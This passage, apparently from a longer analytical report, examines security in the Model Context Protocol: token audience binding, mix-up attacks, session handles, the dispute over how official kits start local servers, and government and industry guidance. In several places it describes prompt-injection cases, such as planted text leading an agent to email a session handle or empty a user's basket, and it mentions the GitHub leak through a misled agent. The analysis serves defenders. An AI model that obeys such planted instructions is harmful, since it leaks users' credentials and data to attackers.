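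The other change lets a user grant permissions in steps. If a token lacks a permission, the server refuses the call and names what is missing, and the client asks the user for it. The client should also request everything it asked for before. If *S*₀ is the first set of permissions and *C*ₖ the set named in the *k*-th refusal, then

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ ∪ *C*ₖ,

so the requested set can grow but not shrink. An assistant that reads mail in the morning and sends one message in the afternoon ends the day with a token for both. The procedure is better than asking for everything at the start, but it falls short of least privilege, which would drop a permission once its task was over. And if the server's first refusal names no permissions, the client requests all those that the server lists.

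### Binding a token to one server

The June 2025 rule has a simple threat behind it. In den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec*, a customer searches the web for an MCP server to manage travel plans and lands on a page that looks genuine. Suppose an attacker runs the server on that page, and she has an account with a real travel service. Without binding, the theft could go like this:

1. The fake server directs her client to the real service's authorization server.
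2. She recognises the sign-in page, because it is the real one, and approves.
3. Her client receives a token and sends it to the fake server with its first request.
4. The attacker presents the token to the real service's MCP server and reads her bookings.

Under the June rule, the client must name the server it intends to use, here the fake one, both when she signs in and when it collects the token. The authorization server records that name in the token as its audience, or refuses to issue the token. A server *s* may accept a token *t* only if

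*s* ∈ aud(*t*),

where aud(*t*) is the set of servers for which the token is valid. The real server isn't in that set, so step 4 fails.

The client, the authorization server and the MCP server must each do their part. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the protection depends on the authorization server supporting it. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in services, reports that many developers still omit the client's part and the MCP server's check.

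Binding also does not protect against a misled agent. In the GitHub leak, every call carried a valid token to the intended server.

### What the July 2026 revision moved

The July changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) lists nine major changes, most of which follow from removing the session. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. But a server can no longer tie a caller's data to a session that the protocol provides. Its developer has to do this in the server's own code, using a handle, an identifier the model copies from one call to the next.

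Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends using random handles that expire and storing data under both the handle and the user's identity from their verified token. Suppose Anna's basket has the handle `k7` and the server stores it under `anna:k7`. If Ben sends `k7` with his own token, the server looks for `ben:k7` and finds nothing.

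In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, argues that the revision shifts enforcement to developers and endpoints. He warns that a handle obtained through planted instructions works as a valid credential. This is true if the server skips the check or has no login, but not if it follows the guidance. He is right that handles are more exposed than the old session identifiers, which travelled in a header outside the model's context. Handles are in that context, so an attacker can plant text that tells the model to copy one into an email.

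The check does not stop attacks that work through the user's own agent, and neither would Kale's remedy of validating every request. If text on a web page leads Anna's agent to empty her basket, the agent sends her token and her handle, so the request passes the check.

#### Fewer requests from servers, and fewer limits in the protocol

Under earlier versions, a server could send requests to the host, for instance to ask the user a question or have the host's model write something. In May the NSA had criticised this reversal of the usual direction because it created attack paths that few people had traced. Under the new version, a server that needs something more can only request it in its reply to a call, and the host then repeats the call with the answers.

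Supabase's head of product says in the Model Context Protocol release post that the change lets Supabase's tools request the user's confirmation before deleting data. A server is well placed to send this request because it can determine what a query will do. But the user still depends on the host to display the request, and a malicious server would not send one.

The maintainers also deprecated three features, which will keep working for at least twelve months. One of them, Roots, lets a host specify which folders a server should work in. The maintainers suggest passing folders as tool arguments or setting them in the server's configuration instead. Configuration is safer because the model writes the arguments, so planted text can influence them, but it can't change the configuration unless another tool can edit the file. The server still has to apply the setting to every call, which the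 reference Git server failed to do in 2025.

Some enforcement became easier because each web request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a tool without reading the message body. But the gateway can't tell from the headers whether an email is going to the user's sister or to a stranger unless the server's developer also copies the tool's arguments into them.

The changelog does not require a host to ask for the user's approval again when a tool's description changes. Hosts can subscribe to notices of changed tools, but they decide how to respond, so they remain responsible for guarding against rug pulls.

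#### Checking who issued the code

The main new duty for hosts answers what security researchers call a mix-up attack. It arises because a host with many servers also deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may control one of them:

1. The user adds a malicious server, and her client starts to sign in at the attacker's authorization server.
2. The attacker redirects her browser to an honest one, such as her mail provider's, and she signs in there.
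3. The client receives the mail provider's code. It still has the attacker's server on record for this sign-in, so it sends the code there.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to her mailbox.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends its secret along with the code. The client must now record the expected authorization server before redirecting the browser, then compare it with the name in the response. If the two differ by even one character, the client must stop.

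The rule leaves one gap because the Model Context Protocol only recommends that authorization servers include their name in the response. If an honest server omits its name and has not announced that it includes one, the client proceeds anyway. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

The table lists the main checks in the current rules and guidance, including some from earlier revisions.

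| Who | What it must or should check | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The authorization server named in an answer is the expected one | Must |
| Host | It uses a client's credentials only with the authorization server that issued them | Must |
| Host | A sign-in address is an ordinary web address, and opening it involves no command program | Must |
| Host | The user has seen and approved the full command before a one-click installation runs it | Must |
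| Host | Local servers run in a sandbox | Should |
| Server | A token is valid and meant for this server, on every request | Must, if it uses authorization |
| Server | A handle belongs to the caller | Should |

The third rule would have prevented the mcp-remote flaw of 2025, in which PowerShell ran a command hidden in a sign-in address.

### Old and new servers in one tool set

According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client that supports only the July revision can't work with a server that supports only an earlier version, and the reverse combination fails too. An old server may return an error, not respond, or process the new client's request under the old rules.

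Most developers will presumably support both. Their clients will try the new version and fall back to the old handshake if the server doesn't recognise it. The official TypeScript software kit uses the old handshake by default, so a developer has to choose the new version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*. The official Python kit's own *Protocol versions* page describes a client that tries the new version first.

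In a mixed tool set, one agent may use the July rules with its mail provider and the 2025 rules with a currency converter that nobody has updated. A server that supports both sets of rules has to protect the old session identifiers and the new handles, and a flaw in either could expose the same data.

### The dispute over the software kits

In April 2026, OX Security challenged how the official kits start local servers, which is by running a command from the host's configuration. OX said that this could be any command, whether or not it started an MCP server, and that the problem should be fixed in the kits. Anthropic called the behaviour expected, arguing that users give permission for what runs and that developers have a duty to check the input they pass to a kit. Anthropic wrote MCP but has since donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with Block and OpenAI, according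 to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

OX's best argument is that the maintainers of the official kits can fix a mistake once for the developers who use them. These few kits account for almost half a billion downloads a month, and many of those developers won't realise that a text field in their web application ends up as a command on their server. If each must write a check, some will forget and others will write a bad one, as happened with Markdownify. Specialists make mistakes too. The NSA lists a 2025 flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, which accepted unverified input and let attackers run code until version 0.14.1. A safer default in the kits would also reach developers who never read security guidance.

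Anthropic's position is that the application must decide whether to run a command, because starting a local server means running one and the kit can't determine where it came from. The same command is harmless if the user typed it on her own laptop but an attack if a stranger submitted it through a web form, and only the application has the information to distinguish these cases. A list of approved programs would give little protection, because it would have to include `npx` and Python, and either can run whatever code its arguments specify.

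The project's security guidance is similar. It describes the local connection as "not inherently vulnerable", but warns about designs in which a separate proxy service starts servers on request. In these designs, an attacker who takes over a web page in the client can make the proxy run commands. The guidance also requires hosts with one-click installation to show the full, exact command.

Anthropic has the stronger argument when a user installs a server herself. Its argument that the user gave permission is much weaker for a web service that accepts configurations from many customers, because the person who submits the command isn't the one whose machine runs it. A kit could at least make mistakes less likely in that case, for example by refusing to start a server from a plain configuration value unless the developer had enabled this. A determined or careless developer could still enable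 it, but most safe defaults have the same limitation and still prevent accidents.

OX's damage estimates need more caution than its description of the mechanism. Kale repeats OX's figure of up to 200,000 servers at risk, but OX sells security products, and the figure describes potential exposure, not break-ins. Kale also cites a late April scan by Censys, a company that maps the internet, which found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet. The two figures may count different things, but if both are roughly right, an outsider can't directly contact most of the servers OX counted. An attacker would have to influence their configuration some other way, and OX's total doesn't show how many servers are vulnerable to that.

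### What each place can see and change

The dispute is over which party has both the information to decide and the power to carry out the decision. The table compares four places where the boundary could be enforced. The kits fall between the protocol and the programs that use it, because they can build a rule into every new host and server but have no information about a particular user's task.

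| Place | What it can see | What it can change | What it misses | Past case it could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | No live traffic | Which fields and checks a conforming program needs | Whether anyone follows the rules; what a call means | Token theft by a fake server |
| Host | The user's request, all tool descriptions, and every call and result | Which calls run, which tools are on, how local servers run | A remote server's code; what happens to data after a call | The GitHub leak |
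| Server | The caller's token, the arguments and its own data | Which calls it accepts and how much it returns | The rest of the context; why the model made the call | Asana's exposure of data between customers |
| Registry | Submitted packages and descriptions, across many users | What it lists, rejects or removes | The user's other tools; code on remote machines; private servers | The impostor `postmark-mcp` |

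Only the host has access to information about the whole tool set. A file reader can't detect that the agent has just read a stranger's web page, or a mail server that a message's text came from a tax return. The host is therefore mostly responsible for blocking harmful combinations of non-malicious tools and for detecting when one tool's description interferes with another tool. Majeed and colleagues found that most open-source hosts don't ask for approval before calling a tool.

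However, a good host can't make up for a bad server. A host could not have detected Asana's mistake, because the server returned other customers' tasks as normal results.

The GitHub leak shows how users and the host can share responsibility. The NSA attributes the leak to the blanket access that users gave GitHub's server, which a narrower token would have limited. But an agent that must use both public and private repositories needs a token that covers both, and then only the host can keep their data apart.

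A registry acts earliest and can protect everyone at once, but its reviews don't cover later changes. The protocol applies most widely but is designed with the least information about any particular case. It helps mainly by giving the other three something to check, such as the audience in a token or the name of a tool in a header.

### What official and industry guidance asks

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. In summary, it advises organisations, mainly those that build or use agents, to introduce agents gradually, give them only low-risk tasks, and enforce strict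 controls on their privileges (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026).

The Australian agency has since become more specific. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended validating third-party tools and giving agents only the permissions that their approved tasks need. On 11 August, it advised individuals to keep agents away from sensitive tasks and to have a person review their actions, particularly where other companies' services are involved (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). A private user who followed this advice would not connect an agent to her main mailbox, which is safe but rules out much of what people buy assistants for.

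The NSA's sheet on MCP, which NSA (2026) released on 20 May, addresses developers and the organisations that use their servers. It says that MCP has spread faster than its security model has developed. Among other things, it objects that a server can change what it does after approval without anyone asking the user, and that many implementations keep few logs or none. It asks organisations to:

- choose servers that somebody still maintains, since many popular ones have been abandoned;
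- apply their strictest code review to MCP servers, especially new ones;
- run servers locally where possible and list them in an internal registry;
- define boundaries between data and the programs that process it.

Running servers locally keeps data away from an outside operator, but it is safe only with the sandboxing that the NSA also suggests.

Some of the NSA's complaints about tokens apply less broadly under the current rules. Each time a client that can't store secrets securely, such as a desktop program, uses a long-lived token, the authorization server must now replace that token. Short lifetimes for ordinary access tokens are still only recommended.

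Industry groups have published similar guidance. OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking web security flaws, has a top-ten list for MCP that includes tool poisoning, command injection and weak authentication. The list mainly helps server developers and reviewers check for known mistakes. Hosts are responsible for most of the measures in the Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief, such as single-step permissions, while registries are responsible for vetted tool directories.

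None of this guidance is law, so an organisation can ignore advice from the agencies, OWASP and the Forum without penalty unless a contract or another rule obliges it to comply. The word MUST in the MCP specification binds only people who want their software to conform, and a server that uses no authorization is exempt from the sign-in rules. A company's own conditions can be stricter in practice. For example, OpenAI can refuse to list a plugin that breaks its guidelines, though it has no such power over a server that users connect themselves.

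The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect the personal data they process with suitable security measures, whether a person or an agent handles it, but it doesn't specify which part of an agent must make which check. If a host, two servers and a registry from four different companies each contributed to a leak, the specification and the guidance would help show what each should have done, but they don't determine who has to pay.
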